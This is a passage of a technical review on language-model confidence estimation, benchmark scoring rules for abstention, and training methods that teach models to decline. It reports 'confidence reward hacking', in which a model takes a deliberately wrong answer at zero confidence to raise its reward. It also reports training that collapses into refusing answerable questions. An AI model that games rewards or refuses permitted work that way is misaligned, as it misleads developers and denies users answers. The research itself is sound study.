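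This suggests that preference training mostly makes the probabilities more extreme, and that developers can undo much of the damage if they have labelled questions and access to the probabilities, which chatbot users don't have. The experiments on names also suggest that post-training can reuse features the model already has. Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the raw Gemma model, before anyone had trained it to decline, and the same features controlled abstention in the chat version.

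The evidence on longer reasoning is weaker. Lacombe and colleagues took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which marks how confident it is in each finding. They removed the mark and asked models to restore it, choosing from low, medium, high and very high. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 49% right, compared with 36% for people without special training. When they let Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer, its accuracy stopped improving and then fell, and it increasingly overstated the panel's confidence.

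That task measures whether a model can predict scientists' confidence in a finding, not how confident the model is in its own answer. Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy to 89%, but the reports are public and print the confidence level right after each statement, so the model may have looked up the answers.

In a reasoning model, the probability of the final words mostly measures whether the model copied its own conclusion. Once a chain of thought has concluded that a book came out in 1938, the model will repeat "1938" in its reply with a probability near 1, however many other years it considered on the way. Running the whole chain of thought several times and comparing the conclusions avoids this problem, but takes much more computation.

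### Correctness or familiarity

A good AUROC doesn't show that a model can estimate its own correctness. Suppose a model answers 100 questions about famous people and gets 80 right, then answers 100 about obscure people and gets 20 right. A signal that only detects fame gives the first group high confidence and the second group low confidence. The chance that a right answer has the higher confidence is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the two tie 32% of the time, so:

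AUROC = 0.64 + ½ × 0.32 = 0.80

That is as good as semantic entropy's average in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues. But for famous people alone, the AUROC is 0.5 because the signal is the same for every answer. The signal would therefore give no warning before the model invented a famous person's unlisted birthday.

A decisive test would compare different facts about the same name. Ferrando and colleagues mainly compared different names, and they left out names for which a model got just one fact right, which are some of the most useful cases for this question. They also found another feature, in a chat model, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones (AUROC 0.73). The feature is also active on news reports that a cause is "under investigation", so it seems to represent something like missing information. But the right and wrong answers were about different names,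 so familiarity with the names could still explain part of the result.

Moon used a different test of whether a model has special access to what it knows. If it does, training on labels based on its own knowledge should make it better at deciding when to abstain than training on labels based on another model's. OLMo 3 7B did no better with its own labels. Moon calls what it learned a "difficulty prior rather than self-knowledge", meaning an estimate of which questions are hard for models in general. Qwen2.5-7B did learn slightly better from its own labels, but Moon trained it only once.

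Other results are hard to explain by familiarity alone. In Gemma 3 27B, probes found almost no trace of the model's later confidence at the end of the question, but a lot after the answer options. If confidence came only from a familiar name in the question, it should have been detectable by the end of the question. Agreement between repeated answers also depends on the particular fact. A model that recognises a researcher but has never seen his birthday will probably give a different date each time, so the entropy of its answers will be high even though the name is familiar.

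The evidence suggests that models contain some information about whether a particular answer is right, and sometimes a good deal, as GPT-4o's answer probabilities show. But when the decision to abstain is left to them, they use that information badly, and cruder cues such as a recognised name can affect the result. A confidence estimate based on one or more finished answers should be safer to rely on than one based on the question alone.

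### Whether the signals work on new subjects

Probes are the method most likely to fail on unfamiliar material, because they learn from labelled examples. Farquhar and colleagues found that their probe performed worse when they trained it on one set of questions and tested it on another. Semantic entropy needs no such training, which was one of their main arguments for it. But turning the entropy into a probability still requires labelled questions from the new subject.

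Nguyen and colleagues had more success with the small network they trained on parts of the commit-abstain circuit. They tested it without retraining on two new datasets, using the ten original models and two larger ones. The network made better decisions than the margin in all 24 cases, by an average of seven percentage points, compared with 12 points on the datasets it was trained on.

A recalibrated P(True) carried over less reliably, as when Moon moved it from trivia to questions that included obscure subjects. When moved from those questions to trivia, it became too cautious but still did better than a plain instruction to abstain at a threshold of 50%. A correction learned on easy questions can set confidence dangerously high on hard ones, while one learned on hard questions mainly causes the model to withhold some right answers on easy ones.

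These change the dataset more than the field. Ferrando and colleagues' features worked across players, films, cities and songs, but all of these are identified by name, and a question about drug interactions or contract law may not depend on a name.

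## Scoring tests so that declining can pay

A model may estimate well how likely its answers are to be right and still answer every question, because developers often choose between models using tests on which declining never improves the score. To change this, someone has to decide how an abstention should score compared with a right answer and a wrong one. Anyone who ranks models by a single number has already made that decision, often without noticing.

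### The price of an abstention

Suppose a model gets a share c of all questions right and a share i wrong, and declines the remaining share d. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention some credit v in between, the model's score is:

score = c + v × d

Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual measures differ only in the value, v, they give an abstention. Accuracy sets v = 0, so declining is as bad as being wrong. The hallucination rate, if it means the share of all questions answered wrongly, sets v = 1, because c + d = 1 − i, so declining is as good as being right. Subtracting wrong answers from right ones is equivalent to setting v = ½, because c + ½d = ½(1 + c − i).

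The credit v for declining is also the threshold t in Chow's rule, so answering raises the expected score when the probability p of being right is above v. Accuracy sets v to 0, so any guess with a chance of being right raises the expected score. The hallucination rate in effect sets v to 1, so answering never scores better than declining.

Zhang and colleagues' two imaginary models, one answering 5% of questions with 99% of its answers right and the other answering 80% with 90% right, come out like this:

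| Measure | Credit for declining | Answers 5% | Answers 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0 | 4.95% | 72% |
| Right minus wrong | ½ | 4.9 points | 64 points |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | 1 | 0.05% | 8% |

The bolder model scores better on the first two measures and worse on the third. The two would tie if an abstention scored about 0.89, which corresponds to an error penalty of about 8.4. These results don't show which model is better at choosing when to decline, because the bolder one might also get 99% right if it gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident about. It could also cut its hallucination rate from 8% to 0.5% by withholding 15 of every 16 answers at random, without getting any better at choosing which ones to withhold.

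This happens on real leaderboards too. In early September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original AA-Omniscience test of Jackson and colleagues, at 1%. The next lowest was 12%. Other models led on accuracy and net score. A model that small can't hold many of the facts in the test, so it presumably got its 1% by declining nearly every question.

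Some developers report accuracy only on the questions a model answers. This avoids having to decide how to score an abstention, but it hides how often the model abstains. The two imaginary models would get 99% and 90%, with no sign that the first declines to answer 95% of the time.

### Printing the rule with the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", which puts the scoring rule in the question itself. Researchers have long subtracted points for errors, but usually only when marking, so the model can't take the penalty into account. Students guess less on an exam when they know it penalises wrong answers. Under an open rubric, a test of plain accuracy would include a statement that only right answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. A test with an error penalty of 1 would include an instruction to abstain if the model's answer is less than 50% likely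 to be right.

The experimenters offered credit for abstaining instead of penalizing errors because they found that incentive simpler to explain. The two scales set the same thresholds, and a small trial with penalties gave similar results.

In February 2026, they put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four leading models. They ran each model alone and with their consistency check, which withholds an answer if a second attempt disagrees with it. Each cell below gives the average score alone, then with the check:

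| Model | No rule stated, L = 0 | No rule stated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowers every model's ordinary accuracy, shown in the first column. A developer who looked only at that column would drop a method that removed about two thirds of Gemini's errors. When the rule is stated, the check raises every score.

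The second column shows that much of this benefit comes from the penalty itself, not from stating it. The check raised scores even on the plain questions when they were marked with a penalty of 1. Based on the published scores, it would have done so for all four models at any penalty above about half a point.

Stating the rule can also raise scores. Three of the four unaided models gained a good deal at L = 1, and Grok 4 went from 0.02 to 0.22, so part of the low score on the plain questions arose because the prompt didn't say that errors would be penalized. Stating the rule can also make the same questions a fairer measure of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5's measured knowledge was nine points too low until the prompt told it to guess.

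The small gains in the third column come from better answers, so they don't show whether declining helps. Abstaining is pointless at L = 0, so Kalai and colleagues used a different procedure there, in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four unaided models scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. A negative score has a simple meaning:

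c − L × i < 0 exactly when c / (c + i) < t

The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was below the confidence threshold in the prompt. When told to answer only if it was more than 90% confident, it got fewer than 90% of its answers right.

Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. That is one possible explanation, but a model could also have a sound estimate of its chance of being right and fail to compare it with the threshold. An overconfident model needs better confidence estimates, while a model with the second fault needs a better way of acting on the estimates it has.

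### Whether models follow the stated threshold

In all cases but one, the four models abstained more as the threshold rose. Moon shows why this might not mean they were following the rule. To follow it, a model must treat abstaining as a permitted reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with the threshold. A prompt that mentions abstaining can raise the abstention rate just by making the model treat it as permitted.

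Moon tested this on 12 small open models, three training stages from each of four families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They answered 500 short factual questions with Kalai and colleagues' rule, and then again with one more line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table gives the average share of questions they declined:

| Prompt | No threshold | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
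|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the stricter threshold also made the models decline slightly less often, when it should have made them decline more often.

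With 93% of questions already declined at t = 0.5, abstention had little room to rise. These models are also weak. When Moon made them answer everything, they got only 35% to 61% right, so a model that rated nearly all its answers below 50% could decline nearly all of them and still follow the rule. But limited room to rise can't explain why abstention also failed to rise without the line, when it was low. It also can't explain why abstention rose by at most 3.4 points in four other open models, which declined between 38% and 66% of questions with the line.

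Individual decisions give stronger evidence. Without the extra line, the models made inconsistent decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, such as declining a question at one threshold and answering it at a stricter one. For one OLMo 3 model, the figure was 40%. Moon notes that the threshold in the prompt might change a model's estimate, so not every reversal is a failure to apply the rule.

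Moon then gave models the probability that their answer was correct, so they did not have to estimate it. The prompt also showed the model its answer, stated the threshold t and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. With a stated probability of 70%, the model should answer at t = 0.5 and abstain at t = 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described a quiz in general terms without showing a question. Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31 with their answers shown, but their abstention rates on ordinary questions still changed by only about three points.

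### Penalties, rewards and larger models

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, ran a similar test called RiskEval on ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, which the researchers varied from 0.1 to 100 points. The models also stated their confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

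The models hardly changed how often they abstained when the penalty for errors changed. On the hardest questions, they kept answering even when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for a right answer. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty either, and it shouldn't, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

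Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and withheld each answer whose stated confidence was below L/(1 + L). They divided all scores by 1 + L, so that the worst possible score is close to −1. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, withholding these answers raised GPT-5-mini's average from −0.54 to −0.09 and GPT-5-nano's from −0.69 to almost exactly zero. They conclude that models have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it.

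These figures support that conclusion less than they seem to. GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 51%, and the threshold is already 91% at L = 10, so the model probably withheld nearly all its answers under the rule. Declining every question scores zero, and none of the ten models scored above zero even with the rule, so the gain mostly shows that the models should have declined to answer on this exam. Their stated confidence was also poorly calibrated, with calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85.

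RiskEval is also demanding because the prompt gives the penalty but leaves the model to work out the threshold. Most of the ten models were small or fast versions, and Wang and colleagues used only 128 questions at each penalty for two of the three sets.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, found that it matters which number changes. Their prompt asks for an answer with a stated confidence, announces points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and adds five principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. If a right answer earns α, a wrong one loses β and an abstention earns γ, answering pays when:

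p > (β + γ) / (α + β)

They varied the points for GPT-5 mini on PopQA. Whenever the model abstained, they made it guess afterwards, which shows whether it had withheld a right answer or a wrong one. The thresholds below follow from the formula:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Answer above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
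| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty for errors a hundredfold did not change the model's behaviour, although it should have made the model decline all but the questions it was surest about. The model did decline more often when the reward for declining was raised a hundredfold, but still not often enough. With 40 points for declining and 1 for a right answer, it should never answer, but the published rates imply that it answered about four questions in ten.

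This fits RiskEval, where only the penalty varied. It is harder to reconcile with Moon's result, because the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' wording is the reward for abstaining. Moon suggests that whether the prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than how much it does. That would explain why mentioning a reward changes a model's behaviour while adjusting the reward between 0.5 and 0.9 has little effect.

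Larger models seem to respond better. Besides the four in Kalai and colleagues' experiment, Moon cites the leading models in a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, which declined more as the penalty grew, but not by enough to maximise their scores. They chose better when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score. Moon also reports that Kumaran and colleagues gave large models an explicit confidence threshold for answering and found that abstention rose with it. But GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. If these questions had four options, like those in the rest of the study, a blind guess would be right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered all of them.

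This evidence suggests that the leading models of 2025 correctly declined more often when the threshold rose, but their behavior was still far from what the scoring rule called for. Small models seem to have reacted mostly to the wording. None of these experiments covers GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

### Objections to stating the rule

People who ask a chatbot about a rash don't state a penalty for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model that behaves well when the prompt spells out the stakes may still guess when they are only implied. A company that builds a medical service can put a threshold in the instructions its model receives before each question, but a general chatbot has to infer the stakes itself.

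In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models with a plain hint about declining and with an instruction to weigh the possible consequences before answering. The hint improved every model's overall score, by between 0.07 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The instruction about consequences raised two models' scores by 0.10 or more and barely changed the other two. Tests with a stated rule therefore can't replace tests without one, because they measure the simpler skill of adjusting when asked.

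A developer could easily raise a score by trying several wordings of the prompt and publishing the best result. At a threshold of 0.75, Moon's models declined 24% of questions when the prompt expressed the rule as point penalties, and 35% and 10% with two other paraphrases. When the prompt gave no threshold and only told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they declined 55%. *Knowing When Not to Answer* found that instructions had similar effects on larger models.

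Fixing the wording for everyone would prevent the worst of this, and using several wordings would show how much the result depends on them. The choice of scale can also affect rankings. If abstentions earn the stated threshold, a program that never answers scores 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 at the four thresholds that Kalai and colleagues used, an average of 0.54. A model that always answers and is right half the time averages 0.5, so it would rank below that program. A model shows skill at declining only if it beats both never answering and always answering at the same threshold.

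Grading is another weak point, because many replies neither answer nor plainly decline. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted a reply as an abstention if it made no real attempt at an answer. Under the plain rule, 12.7% of replies declined openly in the first sentence, and another 7.7% counted as abstentions without doing so. In three of the four model families, nearly all abstentions lacked an open refusal in the first sentence, so a simpler program that searched that sentence for phrases such as "not sure" found almost none of them. For one reasoning model, the abstention rate was 20% according to the main grader and 1% according to the simpler program.

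On a random sample of 240 replies, the language model's grades matched Moon's hand-checked labels 97% of the time and the simpler program's matched 84%, so the language model is the better choice here. Requiring the exact words "I abstain" would make grading easy, but that instruction raised abstention to 91%. Neither grader gives proper credit for "I'd guess 1938, but I'm not certain". Kalai and colleagues say that scoring such hedged answers would be desirable.

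Every scoring rule sets a penalty for errors, including plain accuracy, which sets it at zero. Zero is right for few uses of advice, but any other penalty can also be criticized as arbitrary, since it is hard to say why an error should deduct 3 points and not 2. Testing at several penalties avoids having to defend any one of them.

Lei and colleagues instead try to give each question its own penalty. UtilityBench has 15,000 questions, half of them answerable and half taken from AbstentionBench. Language models looked at four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong response would do the most and the least harm. A statistical model turned these choices into a cost L for each question. Declining an answerable question also has a cost, C, because the user then has to seek help elsewhere, so answering pays when:

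p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With L = 10 and C = 2, the threshold is 73%, compared with 91% if declining were free.

To check the language models' ranking of questions by how much harm an error would do, 25 people made the same kind of choices for 1,500 of the questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.71, which is respectable but leaves plenty of disagreement about individual questions. The judges also couldn't know who was asking, which can change how much harm an error does.

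The ranking of the 20 models Lei and colleagues tested stayed nearly the same for any penalty for needless abstention (C) from 0.5 to 4, but changed substantially from 16 upwards. Scoring with penalties also separated models with similar accuracy. Qwen3.5 Plus and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got about 61% of the answerable questions right, but scored 0.76 and 0.82 overall. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% of them right, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5, but scored no better because it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions. Half the questions call for abstention, which is surely far more than in ordinary use, so the test favours cautious models.

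### What to report

A sound report starts with coverage, the share of questions the model answered, because the other figures can't be interpreted without it. Zong and colleagues compared their prompt, I-CALM, with a plain instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. With the plain instruction, only 22% of GPT-5 mini's answers on PopQA were wrong, compared with 36% with I-CALM. But the model answered only 29% of the questions with the plain instruction, compared with 56% with I-CALM. The small Llama 3 8B had an error rate of 12% with the plain instruction, but it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

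Risk, the share of answers that are wrong, is therefore comparable only at the same coverage. This requires a confidence score for at least one of the methods, so that the evaluator can move its cut-off until both answer equally often. Zong and colleagues did this by ranking answers by stated confidence and keeping as many as I-CALM had given:

| Model | Coverage | Risk, I-CALM | Risk, stated confidence |
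|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 36% | 32% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 71% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45% | 52% | 57% |

I-CALM was worse on one model, about equal on another and better on the third. The paper's headline result is a 28.7% average improvement in abstention quality. The changes for the three models were about −8%, +16% and +78%, so most of that average comes from the small Llama.

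To test whether a model responds to the stated threshold, evaluators need to ask it the same questions at several thresholds, including zero, where it should always answer. They should report the average abstention rate at each threshold. That average can hide reversals that cancel out, so they should also report the share of questions that the model declined at a lower threshold and answered at a higher one. Repeating the test with at least one other wording would show whether the model is responding to the number or to the phrase around it.

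Finally, evaluators should report which questions the model declined, since two models with the same coverage may withhold very different answers. Zong and colleagues' method of asking for a guess after every abstention makes this possible. They combine the results in one figure:

J = share of wrong answers withheld + share of right answers given − 1

A model that declines at random has a J of about 0, and a perfect one has a J of 1. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini scored 0.35 with the plain instruction, withholding 88% of its wrong answers but also more than half of its right ones. With I-CALM it scored 0.44, withholding 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. J still varies somewhat with coverage, so, like risk, it is best compared between methods that answer equally often.

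A model's forced guess isn't always the answer it would have given without being forced. Moon compared the questions that models declined with those they would have declined at the same coverage based on P(True), their own rating of a finished answer. On average, the models' actual choices lost about 7 more right answers per 100 abstentions. That figure ranged from 1 to 15, depending on how Moon treated answers that changed between prompts. An evaluator who reports only one such figure should say how often the answers changed.

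## Building a system that declines at the right time

Stating in the prompt how serious an error would be doesn't reliably make a model decline at the right time. A developer who wants more reliable behavior must change the model or add components around it.

Abstention training changes the model so that it declines some questions itself. In selective answering, a separate program withholds the model's answer if a confidence estimate is too low. Conformal abstention is selective answering with a confidence cut-off chosen to keep the error rate below a stated limit.

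### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

R-Tuning, from 2024, is the simplest form of abstention training. The developer asks the model a set of training questions, marks its answers, and pairs each question the model got wrong with an admission that it doesn't know. Ordinary fine-tuning on these pairs then makes such admissions more likely.

Later researchers have built the pairs differently. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked the model each question 256 times and used "I don't know" as the label if every answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept the correct answer in every training example and added "I am sure" if the model had got the question right or "I am unsure" if it hadn't.

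The labels describe what the model knew before training, but training changes what it knows. The model may also learn to decline too readily. Wei and colleagues trained a model this way on factual questions, then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It declined 91% of them and got 2% right, although it had got 83% right before the training.

### Rewarding an abstention more than an error

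Reinforcement learning avoids fixed labels by scoring the replies that the model gives during training. TruthRL, the method of Wei and colleagues, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For each question, the model writes a group of replies. Training then makes each reply more or less likely according to its advantage, which compares its reward r with the rest of the group:

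advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

Suppose the model writes four replies to one question. One is right, one is an abstention and two are wrong. The table compares TruthRL with a two-way reward that gives −1 to everything except a right answer:

| Reply | Two-way reward | Advantage | TruthRL reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
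| Abstains | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

The two-way reward discourages the abstention as strongly as the errors. TruthRL encourages it slightly because the group's average reward is below zero, which happens whenever wrong replies outnumber right ones. The method therefore applies Chow's rule, with an error penalty of 1, to the model's own attempts. With two right replies and one wrong one, the abstention would have had a negative advantage.

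Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. These are the results for Llama on CRAG when it also received retrieved documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 44% | 8% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 51% | 49% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 48% | 33% | 19% |
| Two-way reward | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 57% | 19% | 24% |

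The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the reward. Per 100 questions, TruthRL gave about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones. On the hardest questions, which almost no method got right, TruthRL declined 84.5% and answered the rest wrongly.

One refinement, a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions the model could never answer before training, made the results slightly worse. Wei and colleagues attribute this to labels going out of date during training, as R-Tuning's do.

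Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, let the developer choose the error penalty L, in a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5 4B for each penalty on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics. The last two columns below apply an error penalty of 1 or 10 to the published rates, in points per 100 problems:

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 10 |
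|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% | 60 | 35 |

Training with a penalty of 1 was a good tradeoff, since it removed about five wrong answers for each right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost seven right answers for each further error avoided, which is worthwhile only where errors are very harmful. The figures may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers used the same validation problems to choose which stage of each training run to report and to measure the results.

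### How training can end in silence

A heavy penalty can also teach a model to decline everything. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually declined every puzzle. With a penalty of 10, it was declining 97% of the easy puzzles by step 80, but only about 10% of them by step 300.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this happens. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question and m the expected score for answering it, so the expected reward is p × m. The model sets p through an internal score v, with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). Raising v slightly then changes the expected reward at the rate:

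p(1 − p) × m

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25m, but at p = 0.001 it is about 0.001m. A model that has nearly stopped answering therefore gets almost no signal to start again, even on questions where answering would be better.

Developers often add an anchor to prevent this kind of drift, in the form of a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Che and colleagues prove that the anchor's pull on v has the strength:

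β × p(1 − p) × (v₀ − v)

Here v₀ is the starting value of v and β is the weight of the anchor. The anchor's pull contains the same factor, p(1 − p), so it fades as p approaches 0 or 1, which is when it is needed.

Suppose that half the training questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 20% chance. With an error penalty of 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one loses 3.4. If the model could adjust v, its tendency to answer, separately for each question, it would learn to abstain only on the hard ones. But much of what determines v is shared across questions, and answering loses about 1.5 points on average over both kinds. Training therefore lowers v for all questions, including the easy ones. The average reward rises from −1.5 towards 0 as this happens, so the training curve shows steady improvement.

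Che and colleagues reproduced the collapse by training Qwen2.5 1.5B on trivia questions. They tracked 500 other questions that the model could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. The model still got 94% to 97% of them right when forced to answer, so it had not lost the knowledge. When they removed only the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger, 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more, and then recovered on most of these questions.

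A model can collapse only if answering every question would lose points overall, which happens when its average accuracy on the training questions is below L/(1 + L) for a penalty of L. This roughly fits the puzzle experiments, where the copy trained without a penalty got 84% right and the threshold is 83% at a penalty of 5, 91% at 10 and 95% at 20. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee collapse. By the same rough arithmetic, the MATH model trained with a penalty of 10 also met it, and it still answered two thirds of the problems.

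TruthRL may have avoided this because its penalty was only 1. With the two-way reward, Llama answered nearly every CRAG question and got 60% right, so answering everything would have earned points overall. A heavier penalty might not have worked as intended, because training divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can cancel the penalty's size. If one reply in a group of five is a wrong answer and the rest are abstentions, the wrong answer's advantage is −2 whether the penalty is 1 or 9. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, training applies a confidence threshold of one half, whatever penalty the developer chose.

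Their experiments made collapse easy to observe. They chose a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points, and the model had to choose between answering and refusing with its first word. A chatbot that can refuse in many ways, or halfway through a reply, may behave differently.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A developer can avoid the collapse by making the model answer every training question and rewarding it for stating its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, examines its own doubts and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus a Brier penalty:

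reward = o − (c − o)²

where o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 30% confidence, a right answer earns 0.51 and a wrong one loses only 0.09.

If the answer has a true chance q of being right, the expected reward simplifies to:

q² − (c − q)²

As with the Brier score itself, the second term is zero only when the model's stated confidence equals q, the probability that its answer is right. If q is 0.6, the model's expected score is 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.27 if it states 90%. The first term rises with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

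Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.24, but it could get 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this "confidence reward hacking" and show that it can occur on practical datasets. They also prove that the Brier penalty must not have more weight than correctness. If the penalty counts double, an honest model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.12, which is still less than the 0 it would get for a deliberate error at 0% confidence.

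Even with equal weights, a model that is nearly always wrong gains little from small improvements, because q² is almost flat near zero. Che and colleagues therefore recommend giving correctness more weight than the Brier penalty, and they give it twice as much in their own experiments.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so that the model couldn't be sure of every answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science:

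| Training | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: right | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness, with a separate model to judge confidence | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

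RLCR nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 points, which is far too large for anyone choosing a threshold of 75% or 90%. The ranking of answers by confidence degraded much less, with an AUROC of 0.68. A developer could therefore keep the ranking and choose a new threshold for each kind of question.

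Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) arrived at the same reward in a different way in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first put Kalai and colleagues' stated thresholds into the training prompts, choosing each one at random. This failed because the model declined about as often at every threshold, and it declined too often even when errors carried no penalty.

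They then had the model state its confidence and imagined a program that uses it to answer or abstain on the model's behalf at every possible threshold. If all thresholds are equally likely, the program's average score, suitably scaled, equals the RLCR reward. Training with this reward therefore prepares one model for users with every tolerance for error.

Researchers trained Qwen3 4B on mathematics and measured how much abstaining improved its ratio of right answers to wrong ones, averaged over all abstention thresholds. On a hard mathematics test, Qwen's ratio more than doubled, while GPT-5's rose by about a quarter. These figures assume that the reported logarithms are natural ones. Each model's gain is relative to its own ratio when it answers every question, so the result doesn't mean that Qwen gave better answers than GPT-5.

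The small model answered far fewer of SimpleQA's factual questions correctly than Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but its calibration error was similar to theirs.

### Leaving the decision outside the model

Even if a model is trained to state its confidence, the system still needs a rule for deciding when to answer. In selective answering, the model answers every question, an estimator gives each answer a confidence score, and a program releases only the answers that score above a cut-off. The score could be the model's stated confidence, the agreement between repeated answers, or the output of a probe on the model's activations.

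Zhang and colleagues asked whether abstention training does anything that this simpler arrangement can't. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, without search. They trained each model with TruthRL and counted how many questions it answered. Then they set a cut-off for the version from before this training so that it answered the same number.

At equal coverage, a method can have a lower error rate only if it gives better answers or withholds worse ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of withholding by checking how often the original model had been wrong on the questions that each method declined:

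| Method | Declined questions that the original model got wrong |
|---|---|
| Selective answering, using answer probabilities | 59.5% |
| Selective answering, using semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

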